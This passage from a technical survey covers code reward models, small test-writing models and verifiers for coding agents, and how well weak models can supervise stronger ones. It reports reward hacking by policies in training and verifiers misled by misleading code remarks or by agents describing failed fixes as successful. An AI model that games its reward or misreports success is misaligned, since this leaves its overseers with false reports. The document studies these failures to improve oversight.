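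A fixed reward model also can't adapt as the policy's mistakes change. *ExecuCritic* (2026) proposes continually training a critic on the coder's current outputs. The critic shares the coder's underlying model, so it is no smaller than the coder. It also works alongside execution rewards, so training still requires tests.

### Why the other reward models did worse

On the larger mixture of 44,000 problems, training with the original Skywork model collapsed. Responses became extremely long and the reward fell rapidly, unlike in ordinary over-optimization. The best policy from before the collapse averaged 31.0. Training with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but performance declined steadily. The policy trained with it averaged 32.4, compared with 25.0 for the untrained policy, so the decline presumably followed an early improvement.

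An ablation on DeepCoder separates the effect of the safeguards from that of the training data. With the original Skywork model and no safeguards, the policy averaged 29.3. Adding the syntax check and reward shaping raised this to 32.0, and replacing Skywork with CodeScaler raised it to 38.6. So the safeguards account for about 2.7 points of the improvement, and the new training data for the other 6.6. A general-purpose reward model with the safeguards achieved 58% of the gain that tests produced, although it never trained on DeepCoder's test results.

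The effect of that training is surprisingly hard to see in ordinary accuracy. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested all these reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs in eight languages, and on program pairs from *Aletheia*'s adversarial set, which includes misleading remarks. The next table shows their results beside those of Zhu and colleagues.

| Reward model | Policy after training | Best-of-8 | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on misleading Python pairs |
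|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler 8B | 38.6 | 44.2 | 87.4% | 75.4% |
| CodeScaler 4B | 37.2 | 39.8 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CodeScaler 1.7B | 35.4 | 38.2 | 80.9% | 65.0% |
| AceCodeRM 7B | 33.2 | 40.5 | 82.5% | 63.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 29.3 | 41.2 | 87.3% | 57.7% |

The smallest CodeScaler is worse than AceCodeRM at picking the best of eight programs, but it trains a better policy. Skywork is second-best in the table at this task but is the worst reward for training. The rankings may differ partly because CodeScaler learned from programs written by the policy it later trained, while the best-of-8 test apparently used a different generator. The safeguards may also contribute, since they only matter in training and the original Skywork model ran without them.

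On ordinary pairs, CodeScaler's extra training made almost no difference at 8 billion parameters, and the two smaller versions did slightly worse than the Skywork models they started from. On misleading pairs, the same training raised the largest model's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.4%, where chance is 50%. The last column, accuracy on misleading pairs, is the only one of the three that ranks the reward models in the same order as the policies they trained. This is plausible because training moves a policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, and a reward model that misleading remarks can't easily fool should leave fewer errors to exploit. But with five reward models and several measures to choose from, the match could be a coincidence, and in Java, AceCodeRM and the smallest CodeScaler swap places.

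Paul and colleagues also report that most reward models did substantially worse on code changes from GitHub commits than on contest programs. CodeScaler's training problems were all contest-style, the kind for which good tests are easiest to find.

### AceCoder and CodeRM-NT

Results before CodeScaler were less encouraging. For AceCodeRM, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite existing coding questions and invent about 20 tests for each. A 32-billion-parameter model then wrote one solution per question, and Zeng's team deleted any test that the solution failed. If the solution was wrong, this would delete good tests and keep bad ones. The researchers formed about 300,000 pairs of programs. In each pair, the preferred program passed more than 80% of the tests, and its pass rate was at least 40 percentage points higher than the other's.

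They then trained three 7-billion-parameter policies, once with AceCodeRM and once with the synthetic tests.

| Policy | Untrained | With AceCodeRM | With synthetic tests | Share of execution gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 | 146% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 14% |

The shares of 146% and 14% mean very little, because the tests improved those policies by only 1.3 and 0.7 points. The tests improved the base model more, and AceCodeRM recovered 59% of that gain on average. The policy improved by more than 20 points on HumanEval but got worse on four of the nine benchmark scores, including LiveCodeBench, where it fell from 28.7 to 25.7. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without writing better programs.

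CodeRM-NT, a more recent reward model, uses no unit tests, even for its labels. It is a different model from CodeRM, the test writer discussed in the next section. In *CodeRM-NT*, Xia, Zhang and Sun (2026) used language models to guide a search through possible programs, and labelled the programs by judging records of their execution. They then trained policies with the reward model and compared these policies with ones trained on synthetic tests.

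Hugging Face's *CodeRM-NT* page gives results for five policies with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. CodeRM-NT's policies have higher averages in all five cases, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Across the 30 individual benchmark scores, they score higher on 19, tie on 3 and score lower on 8, so the advantage is small and uneven. Because the page gives no scores for the untrained policies, the share of execution gain recovered cannot be calculated.

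Bad programs also pass synthetic tests more easily than verified tests. Zhu and colleagues describe an rStarCoder problem about arranging flowers, which allows inputs up to 30 but has tests only up to 9. A program that tries every arrangement by plain recursion passes all the tests. It needs about 33,000 final calls for an input of 9, but about 10<sup>17</sup> for an input of 30, which is too many to finish in practice. The program would get full reward under the synthetic tests, but a reward model that recognises this kind of recursion could reject it.

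## CodeRM: a small model that writes tests for larger models' code

The small verifiers discussed so far judge a program by reading it. A small model can instead write tests, which are then run on the program. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write such tests and used them to choose among programs from larger generators. Unlike the filters in Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, this method needs no existing tests for the problem.

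### Training and using the test writer

Training CodeRM required reference solutions and a larger model. Llama 3.1 70B wrote tests for two collections of programming problems, and the researchers ran each test on the problem's reference solution. When a test failed, the 70B model received the output and corrected the test. A weaker model then wrote wrong programs, and the researchers discarded tests that failed to reject them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the remaining tests. This training raised selection accuracy on HumanEval Plus by 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 points without this last filter.

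The generator writes 100 candidate programs and CodeRM writes 100 tests. For each test, CodeRM receives the problem and a candidate program, and writes several inputs with their expected outputs. A program passes the test only if it produces every expected output, and the program that passes the most tests is selected.

The table gives accuracy on HumanEval Plus (HumanEval with the expanded tests), followed by the gains in points on all three benchmarks.

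| Generator | Random choice | CodeRM's choice | Gain, HumanEval Plus | Gain, MBPP Plus | Gain, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 72.0% | 18.43 | 17.51 | 3.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 78.0% | 10.18 | 5.43 | 1.21 |
| Llama3-70B | 73.7% | 78.7% | 4.95 | 3.11 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.0% | 86.4% | 3.42 | 3.61 | 4.37 |

Llama3-70B is almost nine times the size of CodeRM, and CodeRM helps it solve about eight more of the 164 problems in HumanEval Plus. Better generators gain less on this benchmark partly because they have fewer failures to fix. But CodeRM also removes a smaller share of their failures, 19% for Llama3-70B and 20% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 40% for Llama3-8B. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o-mini gains the most.

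CodeRM did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter model that wrote its training data. The comparison with reward models is less clear. CodeRM beat a general-purpose 8-billion-parameter reward model in Ma and colleagues' experiments, but *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* reports that CodeRM's tests were worse at selecting programs than a different reward model.

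### How a vote can be right when most tests are wrong

A single CodeRM test is a mediocre verifier. Ma and colleagues report that 11% of the programs it accepts are wrong and 39% of those it rejects are correct. These rates and their accuracy figures imply the TPR and FPR below. For the 100-test vote, the programs that pass the most tests count as accepted.

| Test writer | One test: TPR | One test: FPR | One test: J | Vote: TPR | Vote: FPR | Vote: J |
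|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 6% | 0.25 | 70% | 21% | 0.49 |
| CodeRM-8B | 50% | 7% | 0.42 | 79% | 18% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 8% | 0.50 | 75% | 18% | 0.57 |

Single tests have a low TPR because each contains several checks, and correct code fails the test if any expected output is wrong. In *CVeDRL*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted about seven checks per CodeRM test on HumanEval Plus. If each expected output were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would be right only 48% of the time.

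A vote over many tests can tolerate these errors. At CodeRM's rates, a correct program would pass about 50 of 100 independent tests and a typical wrong program about 7, so the correct one would win easily. Wrong programs usually fail a wrong test too, so it does no harm unless its expected output matches what a wrong program prints.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Let $p$ be the share of tests that are right, $q$ the chance that a particular wrong program passes a right test, and $s$ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The correct program's average lead per test is then

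$$\mu = p(1-q) - (1-p)s$$

The first term counts right tests that catch the wrong program, and the second counts wrong tests that favour it. $\mu$ is Youden's index for a single test, applied to one problem and one wrong program. If $\mu$ is positive, enough independent tests will almost certainly put the correct program ahead. If it is negative, adding tests makes the wrong choice more likely.

In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, $q$ was 36.5% and $s$ was 9.1%. With those values, $\mu$ is positive as long as more than one test in eight is right.

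Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, says how many tests are enough. With $N$ programs, at least one of them correct, and $M$ tests,

$$P(\text{a wrong program wins or ties}) \le (N-1)\,e^{-M\mu^2/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the lead over the strongest wrong program. Halving $\mu$ means that four times as many tests are needed for the same guarantee. This may be why Ma and colleagues found that extra tests raised accuracy most on hard problems, where test writers make more mistakes. They also tried giving harder problems a larger share of a fixed number of tests, but this added only about half a point at best.

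With $\mu$ = 0.42, 100 programs and 100 tests, the bound is about 1%, but the actual vote accepted 18% of wrong programs. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the vote has to pick a winner even when every candidate is wrong. Also, $\mu$ can be close to zero or negative on some problems even when it averages 0.42. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the tests often share mistakes.

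Suppose a problem asks for the number of days in February of a given year, and a wrong program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Ninety of the 100 tests use ordinary years and have the right answers, so the correct program and the wrong one both pass them. The other ten use years like 1900, which had 28 days in February, and seven of those ten have the wrong answer.

- If the seven wrong answers are scattered, say 27, 30 and 31, both programs fail those tests. The correct program wins by 93 to 90, even though most of the tests that could separate the two are wrong.
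- If all seven expect 29, the wrong program passes them and wins by 97 to 93. With a thousand such tests, it would win by 40.

Variety among the tests can matter more than the accuracy of each one. CodeRM's individual tests are worse than Llama 3.1 70B's, but their combined vote is better. Ma and colleagues think this may be because CodeRM's tests are more diverse.

### What execution supplies and what the writer must know

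Running the tests shows what a program does, so the model doesn't have to predict it, which is the task that small models do worst when they judge code by reading it. To catch the program with `/` in place of `//`, a test writer needs only an input on which the two operators behave differently and the right output for that input. It can also choose inputs that are easy to work out by hand. Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the model to start with an input it can handle reliably, and to redesign the input if it is unsure of the answer. The same tests can check every candidate program.

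Working out the correct output for a test is still difficult, and it gets harder as the problems do. Before any special training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote correct tests 73% of the time for the short exercises in MBPP, but only 21% of the time for CodeForces problems. On a hard problem, solving even a small input may require most of the algorithm, and an input small enough to solve by hand may not reveal the bug.

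Another risk of showing the writer a candidate program is that it can copy the program's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently, because the code and tests often shared a wrong answer. The candidates may also share mistakes with each other. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 34 partly correct programs for one problem failed in 16 patterns, but most failures came from the same faulty approach.

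CodeRM's training may encourage tests that copy the program they check. It always pairs a test with a correct program, so a test that repeats what the program does is always right. In the training example printed in the paper, the program estimates the return on an options trade, and the test computes each expected value with the program's own formula. A case labelled as a positive return expects −45, and one labelled as a zero return expects −36. If the program's formula were wrong, a test written this way would still pass.

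### CVeDRL: a test writer with 0.6 billion parameters

Shi and colleagues trained a much smaller test writer, CVeDRL, with GRPO. Training took about 48 hours on two GPUs. The model receives a problem with a correct program and writes a test, which the researchers run on that program. A test that crashes earns −2, and one with a wrong expected output earns $-2 + D$, where $D$ rates the program's complexity from 0 to 1. A test that passes earns

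$$(1 + D)\,\frac{e^{\alpha c} - 1}{e^{\alpha} - 1}$$

where $c$ is coverage, the share of the program's branches that the test runs, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the reward favours reaching the last few branches. There is also a bonus or penalty of 1 for the format. Coverage alone would be a poor reward because, as *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out, it doesn't reveal wrong expected outputs.

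With CVeDRL's tests, Llama3-70B's accuracy on HumanEval Plus rose from 73.1% to 78.7%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 82.6% to 87.1%. On MBPP Plus, they gained 4.3 and 5.6 points, respectively. Llama3-70B is about 117 times the size of the test writer, a much larger gap than in any of the earlier experiments on code. Before this training, the same small model's tests had improved Llama3-70B's score on HumanEval Plus by less than a point. CVeDRL beat CodeRM on that score by only 0.06 points, a small fraction of one problem, so the two performed about equally well.

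CVeDRL's tests also pass more often than CodeRM's, partly because they contain fewer checks. On HumanEval Plus, 86% of CVeDRL's tests passed, compared with 33% for CodeRM (lower than the 50% implied by Ma and colleagues' data) and 81% for GPT-4o. CVeDRL writes 2.4 checks per test, while CodeRM writes 7.2 and GPT-4o 5.4. If mistakes were independent, the accuracy per check would be about 94% for CVeDRL, 86% for CodeRM and 96% for GPT-4o.

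CVeDRL has the same weakness as CodeRM. The program it receives in training is always correct, so the reward never directly favours tests that catch wrong programs. Shi and colleagues list difficulty in telling correct code from incorrect as a limitation. If each test only recorded what its candidate did, the vote would pick the most common behaviour. MBR-Exec, which chooses programs by how well their outputs agree with those of other candidates, reached 75.5% with Llama3-70B. CVeDRL reached 78.7%, which suggests that its tests do more than identify the most common behaviour.

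The paper's claim that CVeDRL is over 20 times more efficient than CodeRM is based on tokens per second divided by parameter count. The measured time per step fell by less, from 1.78 to 0.66 seconds, which is about 2.7 times faster. CVeDRL also needs fewer tests, since its results level off after about ten.

### Training coders with generated tests

Neither CodeRM nor CVeDRL has been used to train a generator. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a coder and a tester, but the two are always the same size, with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion parameters each. The tester reads the coder's program and writes tests meant to break it. The coder gets more reward for passing tests. Half of the tester's reward is for writing valid tests, and half is for writing tests harder than those the coder failed before. A "mistake book" stores the failed tests to help prevent the coder from losing earlier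 fixes.

| Model size | Untrained coder | Trained on the dataset's tests | Trained with Code-A1 | Share of execution gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.2 | 56.2 | 57.0 | 114% |
| 3B | 60.8 | 65.1 | 66.2 | 123% |
| 7B | 68.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 117% |

These shares are weak evidence about whether a small model can supply correct rewards, because Code-A1 runs every test on a reference solution and replaces wrong expected outputs with the right ones. When the tester wrote only inputs, the 1.5-billion-parameter coder still averaged 56.6, so the tester's expected outputs hardly mattered. Those outputs would have made poor rewards, since even the trained 7-billion-parameter tester got only about 37% of its tests right on a separate benchmark. The comparison is also generous because the dataset, KodCode, has machine-made tests.

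The tester did learn to find useful inputs. In one problem, the coder had to list all distinct triplets of numbers with a given sum. Its program passed the dataset's tests even though it sometimes listed a triplet twice. After training, the tester produced inputs like [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1], which exposed the bug.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning* instead trains one model to write both code and tests, also using reference solutions. Before training, its 7-billion-parameter model solved 28.6% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt. Using the model's own tests to choose among 32 programs raised this to 43.0%. The public example tests alone raised it to 46.0%, and combining the two added only 0.2 points. After training, the model's tests also helped select programs written by stronger models.

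CURE, a system by Wang, Yang and colleagues, comes closest to training a larger generator. It also trains one model to write both programs and tests, but checks them against real tests and needs no reference solutions. The researchers then used tests from the resulting 4-billion-parameter model as the only reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After 150 steps, the larger model improved about as much as it did with real tests.

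In this experiment, the test writer supervised a generator 3.5 times its size, but the test writer was the better programmer. It solved 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt, compared with 33.5% for the generator before training. The test writer also reasons at length, using about 1,600 to 4,700 tokens per test, depending on the benchmark.

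## Verifiers for coding agents that work on whole repositories

Most programs in the earlier experiments fit in one file. A coding agent instead receives a bug report and a copy of a repository. It searches files, runs commands and edits code over dozens of steps, then submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 such tasks from Python projects and runs hidden tests on each patch.

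A patch is hard to judge by reading it alone, because its effect depends on code elsewhere. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models that judged patches in a single call, without exploring the repository, were right 80% to 87% of the time, even though they could compare each patch with a known correct one.

Verifiers for agents usually read the agent's whole record as well as the patch. The record includes the agent's explanations, its commands and their output. Researchers call these verifiers execution-free because they run nothing themselves, but the record includes the results of any tests the agent ran. So the verifier has to predict less about how the code will run than one that reads a contest program.

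### SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 32-billion-parameter verifier on records of 2,636 agent attempts, half of them successful. Given a record, the verifier outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the agent solved the task, and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both. The agent, which also had 32 billion parameters, solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Using the verifier to choose among 16 attempts raised this to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 42.8% of tasks, so the verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement.

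On SWE-bench Lite, another set of 300 tasks, and with different agent software, results with a 7-billion-parameter verifier stopped improving after four attempts, while results with a 32-billion-parameter verifier were still improving at eight. The smaller verifier's results levelled off at the same point whether the agent had 7 or 32 billion parameters, so the limit seems to have been the verifier's own ability rather than its size relative to the agent.

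*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined a 14-billion-parameter verifier with generated tests. The agent and the test writer each had 32 billion parameters. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt. Choosing among 26 attempts raised this to 42.8% with the verifier alone, 43.7% with the tests alone, and 51.0% with both. The combined method keeps the patches that the verifier scores highest, ranks them by the number of tests passed, and breaks ties by the verifier's score. Ties are common because, for most problems, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests distinguished the top correct patches from the top incorrect ones.

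The test writer is as large as the agent, so the full method isn't an example of small models supervising a larger one. But the verifier reached 47.4% with only the repository's existing tests, which gave more than half of the full method's improvement over the verifier alone.

Jain and colleagues worried that the verifier relied on the agent's commentary. In one failed attempt that the verifier wrongly approved, its attention was highest on passages where the agent described its fix as successful. To test this, they trained versions with parts of the input missing. Removing the agent's stated thoughts lowered the score from 42.8% to 41.4%, and removing everything but the patch lowered it to 37.6%. The commands and their output therefore seem to matter more than the commentary.

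### SWE-RM

The reward model in *SWE-RM* (30 billion parameters, 3 billion active) gives the same kind of yes-or-no score as the SWE-Gym verifier, but was trained on about 100,000 records. The researchers collected over 400,000 records from three agents, discarded the unusable ones and labelled the rest by running tests. Some labels are wrong because repository tests can pass incorrect patches. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found this problem by inspecting 212 commits by hand. The final training run took about 20 hours on four nodes of H100 GPUs.

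The next table compares SWE-RM with two earlier verifiers, R2E-Gym's and DeepSWE's, at picking from 32 attempts. DeepSWE's verifier builds on R2E-Gym's. The table covers two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Method | Flash, tasks solved | Max, tasks solved | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% | – | – |
| SWE-Gym verifier | 51.2% | 65.4% | 0.776 | 0.223 |
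| DeepSWE verifier | 53.2% | 66.2% | 0.758 | 0.124 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% | 0.783 | 0.051 |

SWE-RM helps both agents a good deal, while the SWE-Gym verifier does no better than taking a single attempt. Much of the difference may come from how much text each verifier can read, which is up to 32,000 tokens for the SWE-Gym verifier and 256,000 for SWE-RM. When limited to 32,000 tokens, SWE-RM could score only 12.5% of attempts, and its choices solved 67.4% of tasks. These figures rose to 88.3% and 70.6% at 64,000 tokens, and to 100% and 74.4% at 256,000.

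Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 records sometimes picked worse attempts when they had more to choose from, as Cobbe and colleagues' maths verifier eventually did. Beyond 25,000 records, more training data improved their picks little, but their scores kept getting better calibrated.

### Equally good at picking, unequal as rewards

Two early verifiers from the SWE-RM project, A and B, raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively, when used to pick among attempts. When they were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, A produced steady improvement, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

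For example, suppose an agent makes six attempts at a task and three are correct. Two scorers, X and Y, assign the same six scores to these attempts in a different order. The advantages come from the GRPO formula, which *SWE-RM* also uses within a related algorithm.

| Attempt | Result | Score from X | Advantage | Score from Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.9 | +1.29 | 0.9 | +1.29 |
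| 2 | Correct | 0.8 | +0.96 | 0.7 | +0.64 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.7 | +0.64 | 0.1 | −1.29 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.8 | +0.96 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.2 | −0.96 | 0.3 | −0.64 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.1 | −1.29 | 0.2 | −0.96 |

Both scorers pick attempt 1, so they are equally good for best-of-six. But the advantages of the correct attempts add up to 2.89 with X and only 0.64 with Y. Training with Y also makes attempt 4, which is wrong, more likely and attempt 3, which is correct, less likely.

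*SWE-RM* proposes two further measures to catch such differences. The first is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for X and 0.56 for Y, where chance is 0.5. The second is how well calibrated the scores are as probabilities of being correct. To measure it, the researchers sort $n$ attempts into ten bins by score and compute the expected calibration error:

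$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that are correct, and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average score. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

The researchers compute AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together, so a verifier can score well just by recognising easy tasks. CodeScaler's pooled accuracy has the same problem. Recognising easy tasks may be why the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC in the earlier table is almost as high as SWE-RM's, although the SWE-Gym verifier is much worse at choosing among attempts at the same task.

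A verifier can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for training. If it gives every attempt the agent's average success rate, the agent learns nothing from it. So a calibrated reward doesn't always give the same expected update as the true results, although an appendix to *SWE-RM* argues that it does.

A reward doesn't always need to be calibrated, either. If X halved all its scores, it would be badly calibrated, but the advantages would stay the same because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), which predicts an agent's success from an unfinished record, similarly argues that when a judge compares attempts at the same task, its scores can all be too high or too low by the same amount without doing any harm. Errors that differ between attempts distort training, but the expected calibration error doesn't separate them from errors that all the attempts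 share.

Verifier B was worse on both measures, so we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered. Their training data also differed. Both verifiers learned from 20,000 records, but A's came from several agents and several collections of tasks, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one collection of tasks and had four failures for every success.

### SWE-RM as a reward

The main reinforcement learning experiment adds SWE-RM's score $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward from real tests:

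$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A passing patch therefore never gets less than a failing one. The verifier mostly ranks attempts that have the same test result, which is useful when all 16 attempts at a task fail and the tests alone would provide little or no signal. (Calibration has a clearer role here, since the scale of the scores determines how much they count relative to the tests.)

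Combining SWE-RM with tests as the reward produced a policy that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone, a difference of 15 tasks. With SWE-RM as the only reward, the policy improved faster at first but did less well later in training. The researchers also tried a poorly calibrated verifier that was about as good as SWE-RM at picking solutions.

| Reward | Average score |
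|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 27.7 |
| SWE-RM only | 25.9 |
| Tests only | 25.5 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 14.5 |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests on these benchmarks, which is better than one might expect from execution-free rewards on tasks this long. Without the policy's scores from before training, we can't calculate what share of the gain from execution SWE-RM recovered. The poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUC and learned from only 5,000 records, so we can't attribute its failure to calibration alone.

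The policy and the reward model were both 30-billion-parameter models of the same type, so the size ratio was 1. The experiment shows that a learned verifier can provide useful rewards for repository work, but it did not test whether a small verifier can do so for a much larger agent.

### Small critics in 2026

Newer work has paired strong agents with much smaller verifiers, often called critics. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on about 150,000 pieces of work that agents had done for real users. Only 4% had a label for code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version. To use the rest, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model mark each piece for 24 features, such as insufficient testing, and trained the critic to predict these marks as well.

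On SWE-bench Verified, the critic chose among eight attempts per task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, a random choice was right 57.9% of the time and the critic's choice 73.8%. This raises the success rate over all 500 tasks by about 4.7 percentage points.

Part of that gain may come from recognising which model made the attempt. The critic gained 14.8 points over chance when choosing among four attempts from the mixed pool, but only 3.9 when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. A critic trained on code survival without the 24 features gained 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but fell 8.1 points below chance on Opus's, so it had apparently learned cues that worked only for Sonnet. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting whether users kept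 the code.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training examples for a 30-billion-parameter agent. Fine-tuning the agent on these examples raised its score from 46.6% to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks that could easily be noise. Fine-tuning it on examples chosen by actual code survival raised the score to 50.4%.

A verifier can also intervene before the agent finishes. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score the agent's next action. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks one. This raised MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 77.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.6% to 74.3%, while checking alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. The agents' costs rose by 9% and 13%, not counting the cost of the verifier. The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and an untrained version of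 the verifier raised MiniMax to 76.9%.

Checking more steps didn't help. DeepSeek solved 72.5% of tasks when the untrained verifier compared alternatives at every step, and 73.6% when it compared them at 8% of steps. Each comparison gives a weak verifier another chance to replace a good action with a worse one.

The largest size ratios come from critics that give advice. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to read the agent's record every five or ten steps, point out errors and suggest a direction in a sentence or two. The critic raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.4% to 34.8% and o3-mini's from 19.0% to 28.2%. The paper lists o3-mini at 200 billion parameters, which would make it 50 times the critic's size, the largest ratio given in any of these studies. But OpenAI hasn't published o3-mini's size, so the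 ratio of 30 for GPT-OSS-120B is more reliable.

The improvement depended on training, since the same critic without it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score to 16.8%. The training examples came from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model. The results show that a small model can detect when a larger agent is going wrong, for example when the agent repeats a failed command. But the agent can ignore bad advice, whereas a bad reward still affects a policy in training. Among verifiers that score finished attempts, the highest known ratio of agent size to verifier size is only 4.6, for the 32-billion-parameter agent and 7-billion-parameter verifier that Pan and colleagues tested.

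### Longer code

SWE-bench tasks involve large repositories but small changes. Pan and colleagues calculate that the correct patches in the full benchmark edit 33 lines on average. Current agents also write whole systems, and a verifier that can judge a 33-line patch may not be able to judge a whole system.

The best evidence on the effect of code size concerns test suites, not trained verifiers. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests at every code size, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size.

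That figure describes the 90th percentile of the gap, so it applies to unusually bad runs, not typical ones. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Visible tests also got sparser, falling from about ten per thousand lines of code in the shortest group of tasks (an average of 53 tests for 5,100 lines) to about one in the longest (54 for 45,600). Some of the widening gap may therefore come from thinner testing, and more tests might reduce it.

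A verifier that reads code could in principle notice that two features don't work together even if no test combines them. But for 45,600 lines of code, it would have to read about 456,000 tokens, assuming ten tokens per line. That is well over SWE-RM's limit, even without the agent's record.

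## How a verifier's errors change when the generator gets stronger

A verifier's true and false positive rates depend partly on which generator's output it is judging. Developers measure these rates on the generators they have at the time, then use the verifier on stronger ones, or on a policy that improves as it trains. If a verifier gets worse as the generator gets better, the original measurements will overstate its accuracy. The most thorough test of this used maths and general questions rather than code.

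### Fifteen verifiers judging fifteen generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models generate answers, then had each model verify answers from all 15. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions in ordinary language. Each generator answered every question 64 times, and the researchers picked eight of those answers to be judged, half of them correct where possible. The verifiers didn't see the right answers. They wrote out their reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect.

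Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, which could distort a comparison between generators. To measure how often verifiers reject wrong answers (the true negative rate, or one minus the FPR), the researchers kept only the problems that every generator got wrong at least once, and took one wrong answer per generator for each problem. They measured the TPR the same way with correct answers.

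The true positive rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, was above 0.7 for most pairs of models and approached 1 for the strongest generators. But the true negative rate fell sharply as generators improved. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B.

In this example, the verifier has more than twice as many parameters as the stronger generator, so we can't blame its errors on small size. Qwen3-32B is newer and better at maths, and the generator's capability seems to be what matters.

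Zhou and colleagues think weak generators' mistakes are easier to catch because they are more superficial. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1 instead of 13/18. A verifier can spot this contradiction without solving the problem. The researchers had another model check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors and missing conclusions, and found that these became rarer as generators improved. Strong generators more often made an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

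The pattern also held with different prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter model. Two verifiers that reasoned at length showed it too, though their decline seems to have been less steep. Some of the decline could come from marking errors. If 1% of all answers are wrongly marked incorrect, they make up 2% of the apparent mistakes of a generator that fails half the time, but 10% of the apparent mistakes of one that fails a tenth of the time. The researchers used several checks to reduce such errors, and the remaining errors probably can't explain a fall from 68% to 17%.

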